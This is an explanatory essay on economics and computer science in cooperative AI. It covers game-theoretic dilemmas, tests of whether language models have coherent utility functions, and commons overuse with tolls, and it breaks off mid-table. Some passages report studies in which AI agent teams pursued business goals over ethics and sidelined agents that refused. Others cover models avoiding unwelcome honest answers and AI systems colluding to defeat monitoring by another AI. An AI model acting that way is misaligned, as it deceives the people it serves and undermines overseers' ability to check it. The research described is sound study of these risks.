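# Economics and Computer Science in Cooperative AI: Games, Utility, Marginal Cost, Simulation and Verification

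## Games, payoffs and the problem of cooperation

Cooperative AI is research on how AI agents, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that are better for all of them when their goals only partly agree. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. It usually acts for a principal, which is a person or organisation, such as a traveller using a booking assistant or a firm whose software sets its prices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field narrowly as the problem of helping individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare. The paper distinguishes this from alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what its principal intends. It describes alignment as a "vertical" problem between an agent and its principal, and cooperation as a "horizontal" problem among several principals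 whose preferences all count.

Economists use game theory to ask what agents with given goals will do when each one's result depends on what the others do. Computer scientists build the agents and can test the economists' answers by experiment, simulation and machine-checked proof. Shoham (2008) traces much of modern computer science and modern game theory to Princeton in the 1950s under John von Neumann. He adds that mechanism design, a part of game theory, appeals to computer scientists in particular because it involves building things. The designer chooses the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a desired outcome.

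### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff, also called a utility, is a number, and players prefer outcomes that give them higher numbers. The next section discusses whether real AI agents have preferences consistent enough to be represented by such numbers. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

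| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *CoopEval* and point out that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. All four cells follow from this rule if each player starts from 1.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other players do. The column player faces the same comparison, so both defect and each gets 1.

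Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would still be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Two rational players reach the only one of the four outcomes that allows such an improvement.

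In games with this structure, called social dilemmas, each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the gap in general terms. The players' total payoff is higher at the best outcome than at the equilibrium (here 4 against 2), but at the best outcome some player can still gain by deviating (here by 1). The paper claims that the best outcome and the equilibrium diverge systematically in mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. This seems too strong. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by leaving the hunt, so the best outcome is already an equilibrium. The hunters only need enough confidence in each other to choose it. Failures of this kind call for communication or a plan, and may not require changing the payoffs.

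### Nearly aligned agents and the lowest quality

The dilemma can persist even if developers align each agent well with human goals, as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows with an example. Two AI agents together provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the overall quality *q* is the lower of the two levels. Humanity wants a high *q* but is not a player in the game. Each agent's payoff is *q*, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal. The table gives one agent's payoffs, with its own choice down the side and the other agent's choice along the top.

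| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

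No strategy is dominant here, because the best choice depends on what the other agent picks. But level 6 weakly dominates level 7, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Against a 7, choosing 6 yields 10 and choosing 7 yields 9. Against a 6, choosing 6 yields 8 and choosing 7 yields 6. Against anything lower, the two yield the same payoff, since the other agent sets the quality and collects the bonus. We can therefore eliminate 7 for both agents.

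Level 6 was better than level 5 only against a 7, where it paid 10 instead of 9. With 7 gone, 6 can be eliminated too. Against a 6, choosing 5 pays 9 and choosing 6 pays 8; against a 5, choosing 5 pays 7 and choosing 6 pays 5; against anything lower, they pay the same. The same reasoning eliminates 5 in favor of 4, then 4 in favor of 3, and so on until only 1 and 0 remain. Against a 1, choosing 0 pays 4 and choosing 1 pays 3. Against a 0, choosing 0 pays 2 and choosing 1 pays nothing. Both agents therefore choose 0 and get 2 each, when both could have had 9.

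In some games, the order in which weakly dominated strategies are deleted affects which ones remain, but here a stricter argument gives the same result. If an agent's belief about the other's choice gives some chance to 7 or 6, then 6 earns more on average than 7. If it gives no chance to either, let *m* be the highest level it does allow. Choosing *m* earns 2 more than choosing 7 when the other agent also picks *m*, and the same otherwise. So 7 is not the best reply to any belief, and once it is removed, the same argument rules out 6, then 5, and so on until only 0 is left. This is why Conitzer and Oesterheld can state that 0 is the only equilibrium and also the only rationalizable choice, meaning the only one that a rational player could defend given that the other player is rational as well. They add that common learning algorithms would typically converge on 0 if each used only its own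 agent's utility.

The unravelling requires only that the bonus be larger than two steps on the quality scale, because undercutting by one step gives up one step of quality and gets the agent the whole bonus instead of half. With eight levels, a bonus of 4 is more than half of the quality range, so these agents are arguably not all that well aligned. But if quality runs from 0 to 700 in steps of 1 and the bonus is still 4, each agent's payoff differs from what humanity wants by at most 0.6 per cent of the quality range, and 0 is still the only equilibrium. With a bonus of 1, undercutting does not benefit an agent, and two agents at level 7 would stay there. The outcome depends on the size of the conflict relative to the smallest step by which one agent can undercut the other, so with finer steps an even smaller conflict is enough.

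The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994 and describes in *The Traveler's Dilemma* in Scientific American. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques. Each traveller names a price from 2 to 100 dollars, and the airline pays both of them the lower figure, plus 2 dollars for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. By the same logic, both should name 2 dollars, but most people don't. When 51 members of the Game Theory Society played, 45 chose a single number; three of those chose 2, and 33 chose 95 or more. In a laboratory experiment with claims between 80 and 200 cents, the average claim was 180 when the bonus was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents, although the equilibrium is 80 in both cases. Human players respond to the size of the bonus, and they earn more than they would at equilibrium.

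Software may not depart from selfish play in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models, the text-predicting AI systems on which most current agents run, on four social dilemmas, including a small Traveler's Dilemma with prices from 2 to 5. In single-shot play, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so the result describes the models' behaviour only under a selfish instruction. But an agent that bargains for a principal will often have a similar instruction.

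### Teams of aligned agents in practice

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also argues, without the mathematics, that an individual system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Experiments now support this, although much of the evidence involves a different mechanism from the one in the Traveler's Dilemma.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 consulting and software tasks, each with a tension between business goals and ethics. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. In a team, when some agents refused to work on a proposal,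 the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch nearly every case and keep costs low. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point, though on other tasks the gap did not grow with capability. Agents in teams kept to their assigned modules and were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system.

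These agents all had the same goals and none could gain by letting the others down, so they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and changing the payoffs would not address the problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to a conflict of interest, because each agent served a different user and all drew on one resource. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, against 64 per cent for a single agent serving everybody. Selfishness explains only part of this result, since many agents in the larger teams never acted at all. In a related task, four agents had to get code changes merged before a deadline. Telling the Opus 5 agents the order of priority was enough for the team to outperform the single agent, so the problem there looks more like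 a stag hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How the research programme took shape

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, which they named *machina economicus*. They suggested that economists' theories of how to design rules and incentives might suit artificial agents better than people, because the agents would be closer to the rationality the theories assume. As an example, Parkes told Harvard Magazine that Google once sold its search advertisements in auctions where the winner paid its own bid. Advertisers responded with robots that kept adjusting their bids to hold a position on the page, and the traffic overwhelmed the search engines' software. Google switched to charging the next-highest bid, which made it sensible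 to bid what the advertisement was worth, and the constant adjustments subsided. Parkes did not expect machines to be perfectly rational either, because some problems are too hard to compute and AI systems may depart from rationality in their own ways.

Dafoe and colleagues turned these concerns into a programme five years later. They complained that machine learning had concentrated on games of pure conflict, such as chess, go and two-player poker, which leave no room for cooperation and are rare among all possible games. Their agenda has four parts: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the paper led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had 15 million dollars. The foundation helped to fund Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda, which is narrower and more mathematical.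 They want a game theory for players that, unlike humans, can be copies of one another, read one another's code or simulate one another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since made the subject a research priority. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists four areas: what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, how to design rules that hold up when the system has unforeseen abilities, how limits on reasoning change behaviour, and how agents that can show each other their code might collude or commit themselves. In much of this agenda, one player is a human overseer and the other is an AI system that may be misaligned, so the agenda also applies economists' tools to the vertical problem, which Dafoe and colleagues had set aside. These tools do not always transfer easily. For example, a simple linear contract is known to be best for a principal who does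 not know what actions an agent has available, but this result assumes that no action could severely harm the principal, and research on AI is concerned with cases where one could.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on whose payoffs are counted. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma a bystander loses 2 each time a player cooperates. When the players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each still gains 1, but the bystander loses 4, so the total payoff falls by 2. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are likewise cooperating at their customers' expense, and a later section covers pricing algorithms that learn to do this. The two versions of the Traveler's Dilemma differ in how cooperation affects outsiders. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, cooperation between the agents gives the public a high-quality service,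 while in Basu's, cooperation between the travellers costs the airline 200 dollars instead of 4.

For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld grant that people sometimes do not want AI agents to cooperate. Some AI safety proposals depend on rivalry between systems, for instance by having one AI monitor another, and they fail if the systems collude. Dafoe and colleagues also worry about coercion, because an agent that understands its partner well also knows the partner's weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

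They nevertheless propose, as a hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to leave people better off. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. The historical argument is the weakest, since a group can be large and lasting without being good for outsiders. The other two depend heavily on the gains being widely shared. If only a few principals have capable agents, most people are outsiders to the bargain, and the gains in coercive skill don't cancel out.

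## Do AI agents have utility functions?

Each table in the previous section gave a player one fixed number per outcome. Assigning such numbers to an AI agent is a hypothesis about how it chooses. The numbers describe the agent only if its choices are consistent enough to fit some set of numbers, and they predict its behaviour only if the same numbers still fit when someone rewords the problem or reorders the options.

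### What expected utility requires

A utility function gives one outcome a higher number than another exactly when the player prefers it. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the player's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the player either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a player who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences that meet both conditions coherent. The numbers express only an order, so numbering four outcomes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 2, 10 describes the same preferences.

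A ranking of the outcomes is enough to show that defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A ranking is not enough for most games, because a player who is unsure what the other will do is in effect choosing between lotteries. In expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way if they meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some lottery between x and z is as good as y. Independence means that a player who prefers x to y also prefers a coin toss between x and z to a coin toss between y and z, whatever z is. The sizes of the gaps between utilities now matter. A player with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 prefers a certain 2 to an even chance of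 3 or 0, which has an expected utility of 1.5. If the top outcome has utility 10 instead of 3, the ranking is the same, but the gamble's expected utility is 5 and the player takes it.

An agent that violates the four axioms can lose money. If it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, it will pay a small fee for each swap in a series that leaves it with the item it started with. Inconsistent beliefs can lose money too. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent will pay 1.10 dollars for two tickets that together always return 1 dollar. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested language models on the four axioms this year and found widespread violations, but markedly fewer in models that reasoned at length before answering.

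### Testing consistency with prices and budgets

Economists usually test for a utility function by watching what people buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. If x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z through a chain. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then the shopper never buys y when x costs strictly less than y.

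Suppose a chooser has 10 dollars to spend on two goods and buys more of whichever is more expensive. At prices (1, 2) it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, or (2, 4). At prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 2). Each purchase uses the whole budget. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 8 dollars. The chooser could have had that bundle and a little extra, so by buying (2, 4) it revealed a strict preference for (2, 4). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8 dollars, so by the same reasoning the chooser strictly preferred (4, 2). These preferences contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with the quantities of the goods can fit both purchases.

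Afriat's theorem (1967) establishes that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with each good explains all of them. A model that satisfies GARP therefore cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data, as Andrews points out.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how inconsistent a set of purchases is. A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a share *e* of what the chooser spent, and the CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, the chooser spent 10 each time and each rejected bundle cost 8. For any *e* above 0.8, both rejected bundles count as affordable with money to spare, so the contradiction remains until *e* falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. A common interpretation is that the chooser wasted up to a fifth of its budget,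 though economists dispute how literally to take this.

GPT-3.5 did well on an early version of the test. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave it budgets to divide in four areas (risk, time, food and sharing with others) and found average CCEIs above 0.997, higher than those of people in similar experiments. People often fail the test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) applied GARP to an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 passed, and the mean CCEI was 0.870.

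The difficulty of the test depends on its design, so these figures do not show that GPT-3.5 was more rational than people. In the two-purchase example above, a chooser that picked a random point on each budget line would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. Adding goods makes the test easier. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example in which 82 per cent of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Adding budgets makes the test harder, because a new purchase can add a contradiction but never remove one. Chen and colleagues used two goods and relatively few budgets. Consistency may also depend on the prompt. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving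 a model an expert role, such as economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

### Reading preferences from a model's scores

With a person, an economist sees only the choice. With a language model whose weights are public, a researcher can also see the numbers that produced it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then draws one at random with probability

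P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only two answers are possible, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the model picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. At temperature 0.5 the gap of 1 counts double, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks A.

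*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this rule is identical to the logit model of random utility, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in 1972 to analyse human choices. In that model, a chooser's utility for option i is u_i + τε_i, where the ε_i are independent random shocks from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. For a given ε_i, option i wins if every other shock ε_j is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. Because the shocks are independent, the chance of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging that product over all values of ε_i gives 1/K, where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) over all options including i, which is the formula above.

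An econometrician has to infer the u_i from many choices and an assumption about the shocks. If a language model's weights are public, anyone can read the u_i directly from a single run. But the equivalence does not show that a model has preferences. The same formula gives the probabilities for the next word after "The capital of France is", and no one would call those scores utilities. The scores within one prompt always form a consistent ranking because they are numbers, so a test for preferences has to check whether rankings from separate prompts are consistent with each other.

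### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster ran that test on twelve models, seven with public weights and five proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question offered two portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to answer A or B without reasoning first, and they asked every question in both orders. They scored each model on six diagnostics, where 1 is a perfect score.

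| Diagnostic | What a consistent chooser does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Answers only with the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| **Reflexivity** | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| **Monotonicity** | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Transitivity** | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
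| **Continuity** | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models never favoured a plainly worse portfolio, and they seldom ranked portfolios in a circle. They failed when the change should not have mattered. Faced with two identical portfolios, several models nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others shifted the odds between the original two, and the lowest score in the last row is what a fifteenfold change in those odds would produce. (This condition is separate from the independence axiom for lotteries.)

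The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that the order in which two portfolios are presented can decide a model's choice even when the portfolios differ. Among the seven models with public weights, position never decided the answer when one portfolio was plainly better. But the models picked the same position in both orders 14 per cent of the time when the choice was a real trade-off between return and risk, and 42 per cent of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. This contradicts the paper's claim that the bias towards one position has no economic consequence because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are the same. The high transitivity scores also come from answers averaged over the two orders, so a counterparty who asks the question once, in an order it chooses, faces a less consistent agent.

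The researchers then estimated each model's risk aversion, β, by assuming that the model values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. All twelve estimates were positive, so every model was risk-averse, but they ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

That range is wide enough to change decisions. Suppose a cautious portfolio has a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and a bold one has 12 and 30. With Qwen's β, the cautious portfolio is worth 6 − 0.0031 × 136 = 5.6 and the bold one 12 − 0.0031 × 1,044 = 8.8. With Ministral's β, the figures are 4.4 and 0.1. If a principal didn't specify how much risk to take, Qwen would choose the bold portfolio and Ministral the cautious one.

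However, some of this variation comes from how the prompt is worded. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same numbers in a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, low enough that it too should choose the bold portfolio. The estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings tested. The finding that models are risk-averse is therefore more robust than any ranking of models by risk aversion.

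When four of the smaller models explained their reasoning before answering, the position bias grew in all four and switched direction in one. This seems to conflict with the improvement that Tak and colleagues report, though the tests and models differ.

Fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model's weights, worked better. Buchanan and Foster chose two target values of β for Llama 3.1 (8B) and computed the gap between the scores of A and B implied by each target. They trained the model to reproduce those gaps, with penalties for position bias and for reacting to irrelevant options. On new questions, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimated β of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put them just outside. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions.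 Independence of irrelevant alternatives improved slightly in the nearly risk-neutral version and fell from 0.920 to 0.800 in the other. A principal can therefore train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, at least for questions like those used in training.

### The dispute over coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues looked beyond investment choices and claimed that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They asked 23 models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models,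 and the utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing; GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the method had forced the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries but allowed a neutral answer, it answered "no preference" for every pair. Without the neutral answer, a ranking reappeared.

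This shows that GPT-4o does not always apply the disturbing ranking when it compares lives. It could still have a utility function, because valuing all lives equally is also a complete and transitive preference. But an indifferent chooser would answer at random when forced to choose, and GPT-4o's forced answers had a pattern that needs explaining.

The survey experiments by Khan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with stable values. The researchers asked five models 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues handled order effects by averaging over both orders, which is reasonable for estimating an underlying ranking. But this method records a model that always answers A as indifferent,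 even though it consistently chooses by position.

Research in 2026 turned to whether these rankings affect a model's other behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) classes the evidence from Mazeika and colleagues as stated preferences, which often diverge from behaviour in both people and models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues on that point.

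In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found little evidence that models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first replicated the coherent rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could work harder, since entries written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Outcomes did have some effect, because promising to fund something harmful made the entries worse.

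One weakness of the experiment is that in three of the four sets of outcomes both promises were to save lives, so even the lower-ranked outcome was a good cause. Still, the result matters for game theory, because game theorists who use a payoff matrix assume that players act to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. These models responded to instructions but did not act on their own rankings, even though the rankings were consistent. The payoffs in an agent's matrix may therefore come mainly from its prompt, as they did when Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points.

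### Instructions as incomplete contracts

If an agent's goals come from its instructions and training, they can only be as complete as those are. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare designing a reward, the score that an AI system learns to increase, to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance, and practically all contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything. Law, custom and common sense fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. AI agents fill the gaps in their goals with whatever they picked up in training, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing," as Hadfield and Koh write.

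Suppose a firm tells a purchasing agent to find the lowest price. One supplier charges 90 and delivers late 20 per cent of the time, while another charges 95 and is late 2 per cent of the time. A late delivery costs the firm 50. The expected cost is 90 + 10 = 100 with the first supplier and 95 + 1 = 96 with the second, but the agent chooses the first because its price is lower. It would do so every time and pass any test of consistency. Consistent choices show that an agent has some objective, but not that it has the objective its principal wants.

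Such errors can also distort markets. Hadfield and Koh note that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested all leaned towards caution, so agents acting for principals who don't mind risk would err in the same direction whichever model they ran on.

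Fine-tuning a model to a target β is like adding one clause to the contract. It helps a principal who knows that risk matters and can say how much, but it doesn't fill gaps that nobody has noticed. The target doesn't have to match the principal's own attitude to risk, because a principal can sometimes gain by giving its agent different preferences, as the next section explains.

### When payoffs depend on the wording

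Some predictions hold even when an agent's utilities are unstable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that prefers a higher payoff for itself defects whatever its attitude to risk. The perfect monotonicity scores suggest that models can recognise an option that is better in every respect when the prompt presents it clearly. The prediction of defection fails only if the prompt's wording changes the agent's preferences, for example so that it gives weight to the other player's payoff.

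Arguments that eliminate strategies step by step, as in the quality game of the previous section, are less secure because they depend on an option nobody would choose having no effect on the choice among the others. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, such an option did affect the models' choices. A counterparty could exploit this by adding a worthless option to its offer to move an agent towards one of the serious ones.

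Games that depend on trust suffer most. Suppose that two agents can each join a shared project or invest alone. The project returns 40 per cent if both join and nothing to an agent that joins alone, while investing alone returns a certain 20 per cent. This is a stag hunt. Under the utility formula above, an agent with Ministral's β of 0.0114 joins only if it thinks the other will join with a probability of at least 71 per cent. With the β of 0.0043 from the compact wording, 55 per cent is enough. (The example assumes that a model's attitude to investment risk carries over to games, which the experiment did not test.)

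Suppose many such agents meet in random pairs, and all of them initially expect 60 per cent of the others to join. If every agent has the compact prompt, they all join, and their experience confirms that joining pays. If half of them have the longer prompt, that half stays out. The rest then find that only 50 per cent of their partners join, which is below the 55 per cent they need, so they stop joining too. The returns and initial probabilities are the same in both populations, so an analyst who knew only the monetary payoffs could not tell which population would end up cooperating.

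## Marginal cost and the overuse of shared resources

In most of the games so far, each agent picked from a short list of options. Agents often choose an amount instead, such as how many tokens to spend or how many requests to send to a server. Economists analyse such choices one unit at a time. The marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to the agent, and the marginal cost is what the agent gives up to get it. An agent gains from taking another unit as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost, so it stops where the two are equal.

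In this decision, the player counts only the cost it bears itself, its private marginal cost. The social marginal cost also includes what the unit costs everybody else. The difference between them is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the one who decides. If an agent's extra request slows a server for ten users, the agent counts the delay to its own principal and ignores the delay to the other nine. It therefore keeps sending requests after the point where another one does the group more harm than good.

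### A pool with two agents or five

Suppose n agents draw on a common pool. Agent i draws x_i units, the total is X, and each unit is worth 12 − X to the agent that holds it, so units lose value as the agents draw more. The group's total value is X(12 − X), which peaks at 36 when X = 6.

If units are finely divisible, an agent that draws slightly more gains 12 − X per extra unit, but each extra unit lowers the value of every other unit by 1. The agent bears that loss only on its own x_i units, so its private marginal cost is x_i and it stops when 12 − X = x_i. The social marginal cost is X, because the loss falls on all the units. The group does best when 12 − X = X, which again gives X = 6.

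Two separate agents each stop drawing when 12 − 2x = x, so each draws 4. Together they draw 8, each unit is worth 4, and the pool yields 32. Five agents stop when 12 − 5x = x, so each draws 2. Together they draw 10, each unit is worth 2, and the pool yields 20. The last column of the table gives the toll per unit that would bring the total draw back to 6.

| Agents | Each draws | Total drawn | Value of a unit | Value to each agent | Total value | Toll |
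|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| **2** | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| **5** | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |
| **11** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5.45 |

In general, n agents together obtain a share 4n/(n + 1)² of the best total, which approaches zero as n grows. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the economist H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that competition in a fishery open to everybody uses up the surplus it could provide. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it if their members monitor one another and punish overuse with graduated penalties.

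### Charging for the cost to others

A toll on each unit restores the optimum if it equals the cost that a unit imposes on the other agents at that optimum. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. When n agents share a total of 6 equally, each holds 6/n units and the others together hold 6 − 6/n. An extra unit costs the others 1 for each unit they hold, so the toll is 6 − 6/n, which is 3 for two agents and 4.8 for five. With a toll of 3, each of two agents stops when 12 − 2x − 3 = x, so each draws 3 units. With a toll of 4.8, each of five agents draws 1.2 units.

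The agents' principals may still object. Each agent now holds 3 units worth 18 in total and pays 9 in tolls, which leaves its principal with 9, down from 16. Everyone gains only if the operator returns the revenue, for example as a fixed 9 to each principal, which brings each to 18. The refund must not depend on how much an agent draws, because an agent that gets its own toll back has no reason to draw less.

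The operator can recover most of the loss without knowing the exact number of agents. If it believes it serves two agents but serves five, it charges 3 when it should charge 4.8. The five agents then draw 7.5 units with a total value of 33.75, compared with a total value of 20 without a toll. The next section considers the costs of bargaining among the principals, which is an alternative to tolls.

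### Choosing an agent's preferences

So far, each agent has valued the units as its principal does. Suppose one principal instructs its agent to value each unit 3 higher than it is really worth. That agent stops when 15 − X = x₁, and the other still stops when 12 − X = x₂. Adding the two conditions gives 27 − 2X = X, so X = 9, and the agents draw 6 and 3. Each unit is really worth 3, so the first principal earns 18 and the second earns 9, whereas each earned 16 before.

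If both principals give this instruction, each agent draws 5, each unit is worth 2 and each principal earns 10. The choice of instruction is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other reports true value | Other adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
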